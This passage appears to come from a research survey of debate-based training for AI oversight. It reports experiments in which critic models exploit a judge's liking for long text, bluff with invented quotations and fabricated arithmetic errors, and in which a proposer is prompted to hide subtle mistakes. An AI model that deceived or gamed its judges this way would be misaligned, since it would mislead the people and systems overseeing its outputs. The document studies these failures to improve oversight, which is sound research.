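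These results depended on limiting the critic's visible reply to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which exploited the judge's preference for longer text. The team reports in its summary that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. In July, by contrast, the proposals had kept improving despite the spurious criticism. A likely reason for the difference is that the July judges still distinguished correct proposals from wrong ones to some extent, while a judge that rejects nearly everything gives the proposer almost nothing to learn from.

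A word limit is a drawback for studying obfuscation, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges this drawback, and says that debaters trained without such restrictions would probably exploit the judge by default.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely saying that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised the accuracy of the trained answers almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. The reply gave the proposer both a chance to expose a bluff and the last word, which the critic had in the July experiment.

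In a further test, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide a subtle mistake in its reasoning. The proposer complied at first, often clumsily, and once wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, with or without a critic, presumably because correct answers were an easier way to win. This is encouraging, but planting a mistake is easier than constructing a true obfuscated argument, and a model prompted to deceive is a weak substitute for one that has its own reasons to deceive.

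When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it made up arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. The verdicts became worse while the proposer improved about as much as before, the same pattern as in July.

Even a critic that knows the truth may have trouble conveying it. In a separate test, the researchers used the known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for that directly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have stuck too closely to its first impression. If a judge ignores a well-informed critic, the debate leaves the judge uninformed even though the critic found the flaw.

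### Does the critic itself need training?

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment approximated them with best-of-N selection. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sample 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, for some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker Qwen model judged them. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the solution the judge scored highest out of several, and the critic submitted the most damaging of several critiques.

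This method separates useless rewards from misleading ones quite cleanly. If the judge's scores are useless, choosing the highest-scoring solution leaves accuracy unchanged. If they are misleading, accuracy falls as the choice widens. On 28 problems in three fields, the results differed:

- On programming problems, selecting by the judge's scores alone made the proposer win more often and be right less often, so the scores were misleading. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further.
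- On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, selecting by the judge's scores alone already raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A rebuttal helped here too.
- On proofs written for the Lean proof checker, a critic helped, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the proposer win more often. The proposer's defence seems to have persuaded the judge to accept false proofs.

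Longer debates resisted exploitation in two of the three fields. But selecting the critiques and rebuttals as well as the solutions gave no measurable gain over selecting only the solutions. In a later analysis of the same data, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques seemed to help a lot, while picking the most damaging critique seemed to add little. Because there were so few problems, Arcadia Alignment does not rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

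In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, debates against a critic that did not train along with the proposer did no better than training without any critic. One explanation is that a fixed critic may cope with best-of-N selection but not with training. Best-of-N selection chooses among solutions that the model would already produce, separately for each problem, while training can teach the model a trick, such as impersonating the judge, that it applies to every problem.

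In one programming problem, the judge reached the right verdict based on a wrong argument. The problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network with several arms of equal length. For two arms of length one, the proposed formula gives 6. A critic said the true value was 4, and the judge's confidence in the solution fell to zero. The formula is wrong, but the true value is 5. (The first step from the center always reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average.) The same kind of confident miscalculation could have led the judge to reject a correct solution.

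Another problem comes close to obfuscation. The proposed program looks for the cheapest combination of machines with a search method that can miss the minimum. The critic pointed this out, but the program gave the right result on every example the critic worked through, and even the strongest critiques contained no input on which it failed. On this problem, selecting stronger critiques made the chosen solutions less accurate. This is not a full obfuscated argument, because the critic found the suspicious step, but the critic could not show the judge that the step caused an error. More computation might have produced a failing example.

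### A reward that taught almost nothing

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to keep debaters from benefiting from obfuscation. The questions were about long stories, and a stronger model checked the final subclaim in place of a human judge. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and later runs used models with three and eight billion.

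Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the story. The prover's average reward was negative or close to zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, so checking the last one correctly revealed little about the answer.

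In these runs, the reward seems to have been uninformative rather than misleading. A misleading reward would have pushed the prover towards some kind of false argument that scored well, but this prover hardly changed. An estimator stuck near 50% should have been easy to beat, because under the published rules a prover that knows whether the last subclaim is true can gain about half a point each time by saying whether the estimate is too high or too low. The reward stayed near zero, which suggests that the prover could not tell whether the subclaim was true, or that the checks were too noisy to reward it when it could.

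Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. The proofs leave open whether training can find the strategies they describe, but this experiment is weak evidence that larger models would fail too, because its models were small and its debates were shallow. Guan and Hou list both among the limitations. They also did not measure obfuscation, so the results do not show whether the protocol would prevent it once the models could debate competently.

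### Paying only for criticism that holds up

The obvious way to prevent spurious criticism is to reward the critic only for valid criticism. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic names a specific failure in an answer and earns a reward only if an external validator confirms it. The July researchers suggested penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

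Rules that require a confirmed failure would work badly against an obfuscated argument. A critic that knows the conclusion is false but cannot locate the flaw gives a validator nothing to confirm, so the critic gets no reward and the false answer wins. If the critic is instead rewarded for saying "wrong" whenever the judge agrees, it can resist the obfuscated argument, but it can also attack every correct one. As a compromise, one of DeepMind's prompts told a critic that found no error not to call the solution correct, since it might have missed one, and to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. After training, critics with this prompt behaved just like critics told to be honest.

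The judge could also adapt. In 2023, Anthropic described a design in which the judge trains alongside the debaters on questions with known answers, and a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This judge could learn the debaters' current tricks, but it would learn them on questions that somebody can already answer, where short arguments are common and obfuscation is probably rarer. Allowing undecided debates may not help by itself either. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.
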